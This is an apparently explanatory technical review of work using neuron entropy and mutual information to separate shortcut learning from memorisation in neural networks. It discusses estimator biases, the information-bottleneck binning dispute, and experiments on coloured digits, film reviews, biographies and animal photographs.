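Several features of ordinary networks, such as an extreme activation, can change the measurements even when what the network has memorised stays the same. If a neuron's activations spread evenly over 100 bins, its entropy is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If one additional input produces an activation so high that it stretches the range covered by the 100 bins tenfold, all the other inputs fall into the lowest ten bins and the entropy drops to about 3.3 bits. A tester could easily mistake this drop for a sign of a shortcut.

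One solution is to set the range from, say, the 1st to the 99th percentile of the activations and put anything beyond it in the end bins. Bins that each hold the same number of inputs would not work, because every neuron with continuous activations would then have the same entropy. MI is less vulnerable because, as Kraskov and colleagues point out, stretching or compressing a neuron's scale leaves its true MI with other neurons unchanged, as long as the order of its activations stays the same. They suggest rescaling activations to a common spread before estimating MI, and transforming very skewed distributions to make them more even.

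Silent neurons can make entropy and MI support opposite conclusions. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero for every input has zero entropy, and zero MI with every other neuron. If a quarter of a layer's neurons fall silent and the others don't change, the average entropy falls by 25% and the average MI by about 44%. The lower entropy suggests a shortcut, while the lower MI suggests memorised examples. Testers should report the share of silent neurons and calculate the averages with and without them.

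Neurons that are silent for only some inputs can disrupt the nearest-neighbour estimator. Suppose two neurons both output zero for the same 3,000 of 10,000 inputs, and at no other time. Those 3,000 points coincide, so each one's third-nearest neighbour is at distance zero. Each point should contribute about 1.2 nats to the average that gives the MI. If the code counts only points strictly closer than the third neighbour, each contributes about 11.3 nats instead. If it also counts points at the same distance, each contributes about −5.9 nats.

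Kraskov and colleagues warn about such ties and recommend breaking them by adding tiny random noise to the data, around one part in ten billion. The tester should add this noise only for the mutual information calculation. If the noise is also present when the tester computes the entropy, the bins will shrink to fit it, and a completely silent neuron's entropy will rise from zero to almost 6.6 bits. The tester could instead use an estimator designed for data with both repeated and continuous values, such as the one in *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019).

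### How the number of inputs affects the estimate

Too few inputs make binned MI look too high, but they can make the nearest-neighbour estimate too low, because its formula can't give a value above ψ(S) − ψ(k). With k = 3, this limit is about 8.3 nats for 10,000 inputs and 5.3 nats for 500. Two almost identical neurons would therefore appear to share less information in the smaller sample.

The estimator is also less reliable for strongly related neurons because it assumes that points are spread evenly within the small square around each point. *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (2014) illustrates how strongly correlated points instead line up and leave much of the square empty. The activations of neurons that copy the same cue could well line up like this, so the estimates may be least accurate for the pairs that matter most for detecting a shortcut.

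Comparing all networks on the same inputs removes some of these differences. Abdelaleem and colleagues also recommend repeating the estimate on smaller subsets of the data. If the estimate changes steadily as the subsets shrink, it probably hasn't settled at the full sample size either, and extending the trend to larger samples can improve it.

### The dispute over binned estimates

Bansal and colleagues measure the MI between individual neurons. Researchers have argued for years about measuring MI in neural networks, but mostly about the MI between a whole layer and the input or the label. Work on the *information bottleneck*, a theory of how networks learn, uses this layer-level measure.

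Two pairs of neurons can carry the same amount of information about a label but have different MI within each pair. In the earlier example of the photographs, suppose the label depends only on whether there is grass. The two copying neurons together carry 1 bit of information about the label, and the MI between them is also 1 bit. Now suppose the label depends on whether the first unrelated neuron's activation is in its upper two bins. The two unrelated neurons together also carry 1 bit about this label, but the MI between them is zero. A high MI between a layer and the label shows only that the layer contains the information needed to predict the label. A tester also needs labels to measure this MI.

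In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that a layer's MI with the input first rises during training and then falls, and argued that this later compression helps networks generalise. They estimated the MI by binning activations in a network of tanh neurons, whose outputs always lie between −1 and 1. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, disputed the finding. (This Bansal is not the author of the memorisation study.)

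Saxe and colleagues explain that the measured mutual information (MI) depends on how activations fall into bins. As a tanh neuron's weights grow, most of its outputs approach −1 or 1 and collect in two bins, so its measured MI with the input drops to about 1 bit. For a ReLU neuron, about half the inputs produce outputs in the bin at zero, but the other outputs spread out further as the weights grow, so the measured MI rises. Saxe and colleagues add that binning is equivalent to adding noise that the network itself doesn't contain to the activations.

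*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) reviews the same comparison, in which Saxe and colleagues replaced a network's tanh neurons with ReLU neurons. Compression disappeared except in the last layer, whose neurons still had a limited output range. Defenders of the theory replied that Saxe and colleagues did not know how to estimate MI correctly. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen later confirmed in *Information Bottleneck* (2021) that different ways of binning activations can lead to opposite conclusions about the theory. They avoided the problem by studying networks whose activations can take only a limited number of values, so they could calculate MI exactly.

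In an ordinary network with continuous inputs, a layer's activations are an exact function of the input, so the true MI between them is typically infinite. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) points out that the finite numbers binning produces therefore can't be estimates of the true value. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg et al., 2019) made the MI finite by adding noise to the network itself.

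Saxe and colleagues' objection should matter less for pairs of neurons. Two neurons usually depend on many features of the input in different ways, so one activation doesn't determine the other exactly and their MI is finite. The nearest-neighbour estimator also doesn't use bins. But the objection still applies to the entropy measurements. A tanh neuron with large weights may have an entropy of about 1 bit whatever it responds to, the same as a neuron that copies an on/off cue. Low entropy is therefore better evidence of a shortcut if the comparison network has the same kind of neurons and similar-sized weights.

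### Checking whether there are enough inputs

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (October 2026) renews the criticism of binned estimates, arguing that they often depend more on settings such as the number of bins than on the network. In one test on handwritten digits, it compared binned estimates with its own measure across 15 networks. With 8 bins per neuron and a standard correction for small samples, the correlation was 0.69. With 30 bins and the same correction, it was −0.89, so the ranking of the networks by estimated information about the label largely reversed. Without the correction, the correlation was about 0.8 for both numbers of bins.

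The paper's alternative to choosing bins uses the regions that a ReLU network already divides its inputs into. Each neuron is either on or off for a given input, and inputs that produce the same on/off pattern belong to the same region. The method calculates the mutual information between these regions and the labels. Like the information bottleneck studies, it measures how much information a layer carries about the label, not how similar its neurons are.

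Regions can also be too numerous for the data. To detect this, the paper reports the occupancy:

ρ = (number of regions containing at least one input) / (number of inputs)

When ρ is small, most regions contain several inputs, so the estimate is fairly reliable. As ρ approaches 1, almost every input is alone in its region. The region then identifies the input and therefore its label, so the estimate reaches its maximum whether or not the network has learned anything. In networks trained on a simplified version of the handwritten digits, ρ was 0.12 with seven neurons per layer and 0.95 with 25.

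Standard corrections did not solve the problem. Where ρ was above 0.3, one of them lowered the average estimate from about 2.6 bits to −1.2 bits, although MI can't be negative. Where ρ was above 0.9, three others left the estimates within 0.07 bits of the maximum on average. Repeating the training from different random starting points doesn't guard against the problem either, because the estimates varied least where they were least informative. They varied by only 0.002 bits where ρ was above 0.9, compared with about 0.15 bits where it was below 0.05.

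The paper also proposes merging regions in which the network applies nearly the same calculation. Merging helped with moderately sized networks, but the widest ones had too few regions similar enough to merge.

Even at moderate occupancy, a network's regions can carry a lot of information about labels it has not learned. Another test in the paper measured how much the regions of networks trained on randomly permuted labels revealed about the true labels. One network with three layers of 25 neurons had an occupancy of 0.25 and classified only 15.9% of test points correctly, but its regions carried 2.43 of a possible 2.64 bits. In this dataset, points of the same class lie close together, so any sufficiently fine division of the space will separate the classes fairly well. Comparison with a network trained on permuted labels can reveal this, but occupancy alone might not.

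The paper doesn't apply these checks to pairs of neurons, but a tester could adapt them. For binned MI, the equivalent of occupancy is the number of joint cells in use divided by the number of inputs. For the unrelated neurons in the table, this ratio is 1 with either 16 or 8 photographs, which means each photograph has its own cell. Even the correct answer of zero therefore came from the example spreading its 16 photographs evenly over the 16 cells, since 16 photographs chosen at random would rarely fill them all.

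With 10,000 inputs and 100 bins per neuron, two unrelated neurons that spread their activations evenly would have an occupancy of about 0.63. Eight bins per neuron give only 64 joint cells, so occupancy can't exceed 0.0064, and the error from undersampling is less than 0.01 bits. This coarse estimate can't capture fine detail, but it can be used to check the nearest-neighbour result.

Another check is to shuffle one neuron's activations among the inputs and estimate the MI again. Shuffling removes any relationship between the two neurons but keeps each neuron's distribution, so the new estimate should be close to zero. If the average over many shuffles is clearly above or below zero, the estimator is biased for that pair, perhaps because of ties or too few inputs.

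## What the measures show when a network relies on a shortcut

Bansal and colleagues predicted that neurons in a network that relies on a shortcut will have low entropy and high mutual information. Neurons that only copy a two-valued cue fit this pattern, as in the example with 16 photographs. The prediction therefore depends on whether one easy cue spreads to many neurons, even though a few would be enough to classify the training examples.

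### Why one cue might spread

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn the simplest feature that predicts the label. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a demonstration by Shah and colleagues (2020), who joined pairs of images so that a handwritten 0 always came with a car and a handwritten 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, but the networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit. Replacing the vehicle made no difference, even in larger networks or with regularisation. However, the 2026 paper examines the networks' top-ranked features and finds that the networks generally do respond to the vehicles.

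A network can rely on a simple feature even when other features predict the label better. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that image networks learned from a few coarse patterns, although a larger number of fine ones were better predictors. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that a shortcut also becomes easier to learn as it matches the true label more often.

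None of this shows that many neurons carry the same cue, but *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) comes closer with a proof. Each input in the model is a list of numbers, each +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, while the third number is a cue that matches the label in most examples. A two-layer ReLU network learns the cue first, and the network's weight on it grows exponentially. Very early in training, each neuron's weight on the cue takes the same sign as that neuron's effect on the output, and then it grows. In a simulation with ten neurons, where the cue matched the label 90% of the time, the cue came to dominate all the other features.

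LaBonte and Muthukumar's result suggests that MI would be high, though they don't measure it. Some neurons would switch on when the cue is +1 and others when it is −1. Even a neuron from one group and a neuron from the other would share information, because whether one is on largely determines whether the other is.

The most direct independent evidence comes from Park, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *Self-supervised debiasing using low rank regularization*. They measured the effective rank of a layer, which is low when its neurons mostly vary together:

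ρ = −Σᵢ σᵢ log σᵢ

Here σᵢ is the i-th singular value of the table of activations, divided by the sum of all the singular values. It reflects how much the activations vary along one of a set of independent directions. Park and colleagues trained a simple convolutional network, a larger one and a vision transformer on digits with coloured backgrounds and on photographs with different kinds of corruption. In all three, the effective rank was lower when the colour or corruption matched the label more often. On the coloured digits, the neurons of the biased network also formed clearer groups with strongly correlated activations.

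Park and colleagues then tried the reverse, training networks with an added term that rewarded correlation between neurons. On digits whose colour matched the label only 60% of the time, this cut accuracy from 97.8% to 38.2% on images that contradicted the colour cue, but only from 99.5% to 96.3% on images that followed it. Redundant neurons and reliance on a shortcut seem to encourage each other. Effective rank and MI are related but not interchangeable, because effective rank captures only linear relationships and MI can capture any kind. The finding is still useful because theorists had mostly studied low-rank bias in linear networks. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) calls the work on non-linear networks "rather sparse".

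### Four experiments

Bansal and colleagues tested their prediction on two datasets to which they added a cue and two that already contained one. For each version of a dataset, they trained networks that differed only in their random seed.

| Experiment | Network | Versions of the training data | Seeds | Entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Three-layer network, 0.23 million parameters | Five values of α | 10 | Fell as α rose | Rose with α |
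| Sentiment Adjectives | DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | Five values of α | 5 | Fell in later layers | Rose with α |
| Bias-in-Bios | RoBERTa-base, 123 million parameters | Original, gender-balanced and scrubbed of gender words | 5 | Lowest for the original, otherwise no clear order | Higher where gender was easier to read |
| NICO++ | ResNet-18, 11 million parameters | Balanced and unbalanced backgrounds | 5 | Lower for unbalanced | Higher for unbalanced |

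### Coloured digits

In Colored MNIST, the network has to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Bansal and colleagues coloured 0–4 green and 5–9 red in a fraction α of the 50,000 training images, with α set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Validation accuracy fell as α rose, confirming that the networks increasingly relied on colour. Entropy also fell in all three layers, with a particularly sharp drop at α = 1, and more pairs of neurons had high mutual information (MI).

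Network complexity, as measured by the size of the weights, doesn't account for most of the fall in entropy. Easier tasks might produce networks with smaller weights or less complex functions, so Bansal and colleagues checked three standard complexity measures based on weight size. Their correlations with average entropy were between 0.31 and 0.58, compared with 0.96 for validation accuracy.

The paper doesn't say what colour the remaining images get, although this affects what α means. If they got the opposite colour, colour would predict the label perfectly in reverse at α = 0, and networks trained on those images should rely on it as much as those trained at α = 1. The results show a steady trend instead, so the remaining images more likely got random colours. Half of them would then match the rule by chance, and colour would agree with the label in (1 + α)/2 of the images, which is 50%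 at α = 0 and 87.5% at α = 0.75. At α = 0.75, about 6,250 training images would break the rule.

### Film reviews

For Sentiment Adjectives, Bansal and colleagues selected about 6,000 reviews from IMDb, a film website. Each contained at least one word from either a positive list, such as "great" or "excellent", or a negative list, such as "awful" or "poor", but not both. They then fine-tuned (further trained) DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that had already learned from a large amount of text.

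About 67% of these reviews already followed the cue, with a positive word in a positive review or a negative word in a negative one. Bansal and colleagues raised α by changing the labels of the others. The paper's main text defines α as the fraction of examples that follow the cue, but its appendix shows that the original 67% still follow it at α = 0, so the shortcut is present even at the lowest setting. If α is instead the fraction of the remaining third that they relabelled, the five values correspond to about 67%, 75%, 84%, 92% and 100% of reviews following the cue.

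As predicted, entropy in the last two layers fell as α rose, again most sharply at α = 1, and MI increased. At α = 1, the MI values had a tall peak near 0.9, whereas in the small network trained on coloured digits they spread evenly over the whole range. Two neurons that only copy a two-valued cue can share at most 0.69 nats. If the MI values are in nats, as the formula implies, many DistilBERT neurons must also have shared some finer variation, perhaps in how strongly a review points to one class.

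However, the relabelling changes the strength of the correlation and also makes some labels wrong. A favourable review that mentions "a bad day" gets a negative label if it is among those relabelled. At α = 1, about 2,000 of the 6,000 labels contradict the reviewer's opinion. These errors aren't random, unlike the label noise in Bansal and colleagues' other hypothesis, which should raise entropy and lower MI. Entropy fell and MI rose, so the wrong labels can't have acted mainly as noise.

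The more serious problem is that the task changes. When every label matches the adjective, sentiment predicts only two-thirds of the labels, and checking the adjective is the correct rule for the training set. A network that learns this rule may have uniform neurons because the task has become easy, not because it relies on a shortcut when a real feature would work equally well. Colored MNIST avoids this because the digit's shape still determines the label at every value of α. A cleaner version of the film-review experiment would keep the true labels and vary the number of contradicting reviews in a training set of fixed size.

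The two values of α also can't be compared directly across the experiments, partly because the training sets differ in size. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between the length of a rule's description and the length of the description needed for the labels it gets wrong. If a shortcut fails on 10% of examples, a larger dataset contains more failures to describe, while the description of a better rule stays the same length. The theory therefore predicts that more data can move a network from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature, and the paper's tests on partly synthetic data agreed with this prediction.

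### Reading gender from biographies

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced Bias-in-Bios, a collection of online biographies labelled by occupation. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019) reports that it contains 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations. Most of the professors are men, for example, so a network can use gender as a cue to occupation.

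Bansal and colleagues analysed RoBERTa networks that Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) had trained for *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. Some networks learned from full biographies and others from scrubbed ones, which omitted first names and words such as "she" and "husband". The training sets either kept the original proportions of men and women or balanced them within each occupation, by discarding biographies of the more common gender (subsampling) or repeating those of the less common gender (oversampling).

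To compare the networks, Bansal and colleagues used a probe to measure how much each one had encoded gender. A probe is a small classifier that, in this case, learns to predict gender from the network's activations while the network itself stays fixed. Voita and Titov (2020) showed in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* that a probe's accuracy can be misleading. In one test on the lowest layer of a language model, a probe identified words' parts of speech with 93.7% accuracy. Accuracy was higher, at 96.3%, when each word had a randomly chosen tag, because the probe could learn which tag went with each word.

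Voita and Titov instead measure how few bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The sender transmits a small first block without any help from a probe. Both sides then train identical probes on that block and use them to encode the next one, retraining as more labels arrive. Accurate, confident predictions make a block cheap to send. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ

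where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of classes, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next block. If the activations reveal the label clearly, the probe learns quickly and L is small. For the parts of speech in the earlier test, this code needed about 173,000 bits, against 302,000 for the random tags, even though the probe was more accurate on the random tags.

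The final score, called compression, is the length without a probe divided by L. With two genders, each label takes 1 bit without a probe, so a compression of 4 means an average of a quarter of a bit per biography. A higher value means gender is easier to read.

### Where entropy failed

The network trained on the original data had the lowest entropy, as Bansal and colleagues expected, but entropy didn't put the networks trained on balanced or scrubbed data in any consistent order. MI ordered the networks more consistently. It was generally higher in networks in which gender was easier to read, and it clearly separated those trained on scrubbed text from those trained on full text.

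MI's advantage was small if one looks only at averages. The paper's rank correlations imply that average MI agreed with the probe on the order of 12 out of 15 pairs of training sets, and average entropy on 11. The success of entropy on the original data is also less clear than it seems. Orgad and colleagues' own measurements, averaged over ten seeds, show that gender was easier to read after oversampling than after training on the original data:

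| Training data | Compression | Gender gap in predictions | Gap after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The gender gap here is a correlation, which is high if the network recognises women more reliably than men in occupations with many women, and men more reliably than women in occupations with few women. If low entropy reflected how easily a probe can read gender, the oversampled network should have had the lowest entropy.

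The table also shows that a network can contain gender information without using it much. Subsampling reduced the gap from 0.76 to 0.32 but hardly changed how easily the probe could extract gender. When Orgad and colleagues retrained only the last layer on the original data, the gap rose to 0.70, so the earlier layers still contained the information and the previous last layer had made little use of it. An untrained RoBERTa network with random weights had a compression of 5.61, higher than the 4.12 of the network trained on the original data.

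High compression is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on gender, and so is agreement between MI and compression. Bansal and colleagues also ranked the networks by the gap in correct predictions for men and women, a closer measure of actual reliance, and neither MI nor compression agreed with that ranking much more often than chance. Scrubbed networks aren't a shortcut-free comparison either, since De-Arteaga and colleagues found that classifiers can use other words as proxies for gender. This experiment supports a link between MI and readable gender information, but it doesn't establish that MI detects whether a network uses that information.

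### Animals in their usual places

NICO++ is a collection of photographs of objects in different settings. Bansal and colleagues used photographs of six animals, with about 10,000 training images. In the unbalanced training set, each animal had its own common setting: bears appeared on grass, dogs in water, cats in autumn scenes, birds in dim light, horses outdoors and sheep among rocks. In the balanced set, every animal appeared equally often in all these settings. Bansal and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, from scratch on each set and tested it on about 7,800 images with balanced settings.

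Entropy was lower for the network trained on the unbalanced set in all four blocks of layers, and more pairs of neurons had high MI. This matches the prediction on ordinary photographs, but two training sets aren't enough to tell whether the measures change with the degree of reliance on the shortcut. The balanced set also shows each animal in a wider variety of scenes, which could make neurons' responses more varied even if the network trained on the unbalanced set doesn't use a shortcut.

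Both sets, including the balanced one, contain settings or behaviours specific to one animal, such as a roaring bear. A network could use these as cues in either set, so the experiment compares more reliance on shortcuts with less. Intermediate sets, in which an animal appears in its usual setting half or three-quarters of the time, would make the comparison more informative. Another set could keep the same variety of scenes and change only how well they predict the animal.

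### Which layers changed

The vision networks changed throughout their layers, but in DistilBERT, entropy in the first layer was low and similar for every value of α, and the clear differences appeared in the later layers. In RoBERTa, MI and compression were similar for all the training sets in the early layers and diverged towards the final layers, although the layer-by-layer plots cover only one seed.

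Bansal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning captures the shortcut mainly in later layers. The language models all started from the same pretrained weights, while the vision networks started from random ones, so pretraining could explain the contrast between them more than the difference between language and vision does.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, provide a partial check, because their main experiments used pretrained vision networks. They trained some blocks of layers on data with a shortcut and others on clean data, then measured how much each block contributed to the loss of accuracy. No single block accounted for the whole loss. Early layers mostly encoded the shortcut cue, while later ones mostly lost the features that would have been useful without it. Pretraining alone therefore doesn't confine a shortcut to the last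 layers, at least in vision. But these results concern accuracy, and a layer could contribute to the errors without its entropy changing much. Testers should measure several layers, since a shortcut in a fine-tuned language model might not show up in the first few.

### The sharp change at α = 1

In both experiments with planted cues, entropy fell gradually as α rose, then most sharply between α = 0.75 and α = 1. A plausible explanation, which Bansal and colleagues didn't test, is that the shortcut gets every training example right only at α = 1. At any lower value, the network has to fit the remaining examples by learning the real feature or memorising them individually, and either would keep some neurons responding to something other than the cue.

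Some theoretical work supports this inference. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that once a network has learned the shortcut, the examples that follow it contribute little to further training, so the exceptions have more influence. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the cue suppresses the real feature when the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero. They also found preliminary evidence that when the share stays constant, the network eventually learns the real feature too, with separate groups of neurons for the feature and the cue. Such a network would have more variety among its neurons than one that had learned only the cue.

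The evidence also fits a steep but continuous change, in which the absence of exceptions has no special effect. The threshold in Fazla and Hashemi's simplified network, for instance, is well above 90% for a cue only slightly stronger than the real feature. Bansal and colleagues trained no networks between 0.75 and 1, so a threshold anywhere in that range would look like a sharp drop at 1.

Park and colleagues tested several values of α close to 1. On their coloured digits, accuracy on randomly coloured test images was 88.3% when the colour matched the label in 95% of training images, 68.1% at 98%, 36.2% at 99% and 13.6% at 99.5%. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore occurred while the training set still contained exceptions. Entropy might behave differently, though. Training networks at α = 1 and then adding back 10, 100 or 1,000 exceptions would help to test this. A jump in entropy with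 the first few exceptions would suggest that the presence of any exceptions matters, while a smooth rise would suggest that the strength of the correlation does.

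## What the measures show when a network memorises single examples

Bansal and colleagues predicted that memorising single examples would produce high entropy and low mutual information, the opposite of the shortcut pattern. They tested this by shuffling labels in two datasets. Entropy rose and mutual information fell in both, but one dataset needed much more shuffling than the other before entropy rose.

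### Shuffled digits and shuffled reviews

For each dataset, Bansal and colleagues set the label noise, β, to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, then measured the trained networks on held-out inputs.

| | Shuffled MNIST | Shuffled IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | Ten digits | Positive and negative reviews |
| Network | Three-layer network, 0.18 million parameters | DistilBERT, 66 million parameters |
| Starting weights | Random | Pretrained |
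| Training examples | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Passes through the data | 200 | 20 |
| Seeds for each β | 10 | 5 |
| Held-out inputs measured | 10,000 | 5,000 |

In the small network, entropy was clearly higher at β = 0.25 than with no shuffling. With more shuffling, it kept rising in the second and third layers but stayed level in the first. Any amount of shuffling also moved many pairs of neurons in the first layer to low MI values.

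DistilBERT's entropy hardly changed at low β and rose clearly only at high β, so a tester who looked only at entropy could easily miss moderate label noise in a model like this. MI in its first layer fell gradually as β increased. Bansal and colleagues also ranked the networks by average entropy and by average MI, and compared both rankings with the ranking by validation accuracy. On the digits, all three rankings matched. On the reviews, the paper's rank correlations imply that MI put nine of the ten pairs of β values in the same order as accuracy did, and entropy eight.

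### Why the reviews needed more noise

Bansal and colleagues speculate that pretraining explains the contrast. DistilBERT's pretrained weights may limit how much fine-tuning changes the network, so it might still learn about sentiment when some of the labels are wrong. They did not test this by training DistilBERT from random weights on the same reviews.

The experiments also differ in their number of classes, which could explain part of the delay. β is the fraction of labels that are shuffled, and some shuffled labels end up correct by chance. A shuffled label is wrong about 90% of the time with ten equally common digits, but only half the time with two equally common classes. At β = 0.25, about 22.5% of the digit labels are wrong, compared with 12.5% of the review labels. The reviews would need a β of 0.45 to have the same share of wrong labels as the digits.

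DistilBERT also made only a tenth as many passes through its data. Networks tend to learn shared patterns before they fit noise, so at low β its training may have ended before it memorised many of the wrong labels. Validation accuracy can't show whether this happened, because it falls both when a network memorises wrong labels and when it fails to learn the task. Accuracy on the shuffled training labels would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report it.

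Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, used a more direct check on small networks trained on MNIST:

M = I(Ŷ; Ỹ | Y) / H(Ỹ | Y)

Here Y is an image's true label, Ỹ is the possibly wrong label in the training set, and Ŷ is the network's prediction. M is 0 if the predictions carry no information about the training labels beyond what the true labels give, and 1 if they determine the training labels completely. M rose on the training images as the networks memorised more wrong labels, but stayed near zero on held-out images with newly drawn noisy labels.

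The zero is expected, since a network can't have stored errors that didn't exist during training. It also means that the diversity Bansal and colleagues measured on held-out inputs must come from how storing labels changed the network's responses to inputs in general, and isn't a direct measure of the stored labels.

### Why storing examples might raise diversity

As with the concentric circles, the reason may be that memorising individual examples takes a more complex function than applying a shortcut.

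Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, measured how large this difference can be. Instead of training all of a network's weights separately, they fixed the random starting weights and let training adjust a smaller set of numbers:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ is the list of D starting weights, z is a list of d trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random table that turns any change in z into a change in all D weights. They increased d until the network reached 90% of the performance of an ordinarily trained one. A network with 959,610 weights needed about 750 trainable numbers for the true MNIST labels and about 190,000 for shuffled ones, roughly 250 times as many.

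The figure for true labels is based on validation accuracy, but the figure for shuffled labels has to use training accuracy, because validation accuracy never rises above chance when the labels are shuffled. This difference probably doesn't explain much of the gap, since a network with only 750 adjustable numbers has little scope to do much better on its training images than on new ones. Network size doesn't explain the gap either. Across 20 networks trained on the true labels, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, while the required d varied by a factor of only 1.33.

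Li and colleagues found that the network needed 90,000 trainable numbers to store 5,000 shuffled labels, 130,000 for 25,000, and 190,000 for 50,000. It therefore needed 18 numbers per label for the smallest set but only 3.8 for the largest, perhaps because it reuses some of the same computations for many labels. If diversity follows complexity, it should also rise steeply with the first wrong labels and more slowly afterwards, which fits the early jump in Bansal and colleagues' small network.

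That network had about 184,000 parameters in total, slightly fewer than the 190,000 trainable numbers Li and colleagues needed for fully shuffled labels. The two methods aren't equivalent, so this comparison doesn't prove that the small network couldn't fit the labels at β = 1, but it is another reason to check training accuracy before treating the network's high entropy as a sign of memorisation.

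Li and colleagues studied weights, so it still has to be argued that a complex function leads to varied activations. A neuron that gives the same response to every image of the same digit has at most ten different activations, so its entropy can't exceed log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If two images of a seven have different labels, the network has to tell them apart, so some neurons must respond to them differently. With 100 bins, the entropy of such a neuron could reach about 6.6 bits.

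This argument works best for new inputs. A network that has fitted random labels could group its training images by their stored labels, and there are only ten of those too. New images have no stored label, and Attri and Guth's networks gave conflicting answers to them. The difference in entropy might therefore be smaller on training images than on held-out ones. Bansal and colleagues measured only held-out inputs in these experiments, so their results may not carry over to training images.

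### What networks learn from random labels

A network trained on random labels still learns something about its inputs. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) found that the first layer's weights line up with the main directions in which the images vary. They proved this for normally distributed inputs with mean zero. Random labels don't single out any direction, so only the structure of the inputs can shape how the weights vary on average.

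The same alignment appeared with true labels on real photographs, which suggests that the first layer learns similar things in both cases. That might explain why entropy in the first layer of Bansal and colleagues' small network stopped rising after β = 0.25, although nobody has tested this. The alignment can also help with later training, as networks that Maennel and colleagues first trained on random labels often learned a second set of images faster than networks that started from scratch.

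Later layers can also keep information about the true classes. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) considers the hypothesis that a network's layers preserve this information but its final answers don't use it. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) cites evidence that probes on memorising networks can generalise better than the networks themselves. High diversity therefore doesn't mean the network has failed to learn the real pattern.

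Another result from Maennel and colleagues complicates the prediction. They counted how many held-out images activated each neuron before training, after training on random labels, and after further training on a second set of images. In one setting, the neurons ended up responding to far fewer images, especially in later layers, with a large drop right after the switch to the second set. In another setting with a different scale of starting weights and a different number of random classes, activity fell much less.

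Such specialised neurons would lower entropy. A ReLU neuron that is on for half the inputs, with those activations spread evenly over 99 of 100 bins, has an entropy of about 4.3 bits. If it is on for only 5% of inputs, its entropy falls to about 0.6 bits. Memorising single examples could therefore produce low entropy in some networks, particularly after a second round of training.

### Is diversity only complexity?

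If storing examples raises diversity by making the function more complex, a standard measure of complexity might work just as well. Bansal and colleagues checked three such measures, all based on weight size, on the coloured digits. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The 2-norm usually means the most that a layer's weights can stretch an input, and the path norm combines the weights along every route from input to output. The table gives the strength of each correlation but not its direction.

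| | Colored MNIST, entropy | Colored MNIST, MI | Shuffled MNIST, entropy | Shuffled MNIST, MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-norm | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Path norm | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Validation accuracy | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

On shuffled digits, entropy and MI followed weight size more closely than accuracy, so they may add little there to a weight norm, which takes less compute and requires no inputs. On coloured digits, both followed accuracy much more closely than weight size, so they seem to capture something about shortcuts that the norms miss. Bansal and colleagues draw much the same conclusion.

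The paper doesn't report how many points each correlation is based on. If there are only five, one average for each value of α or β, the estimates are very uncertain. An observed correlation of 0.58 from five points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.97, so the contrast between the two datasets may be smaller than it looks.

A correlation near 1 between weight size and diversity doesn't make them the same quantity, because shuffling more labels could increase both without either determining the other. In a ReLU network, multiplying one neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's outputs, the neuron's binned entropy and its true MI with other neurons unchanged, but usually changes the Frobenius norm. Training networks with the same β but different penalties on large weights would show whether diversity depends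 on memorisation or mainly on weight size.

A single norm can be unreliable. Ranking the networks by Frobenius norm matched the order of their validation accuracy perfectly on shuffled digits but exactly reversed it on shuffled reviews. The 2-norm did better on these datasets, matching the accuracy ranking perfectly on the reviews, where the entropy and MI rankings both had errors, and misordering only one pair of β values on the digits. But it had no correlation with accuracy in the film-review shortcut experiment and a slightly negative one on coloured digits. The case for measuring activations is therefore strongest when a tester doesn't know in advance which fault to expect.

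### Wrong labels and unusual examples in real data

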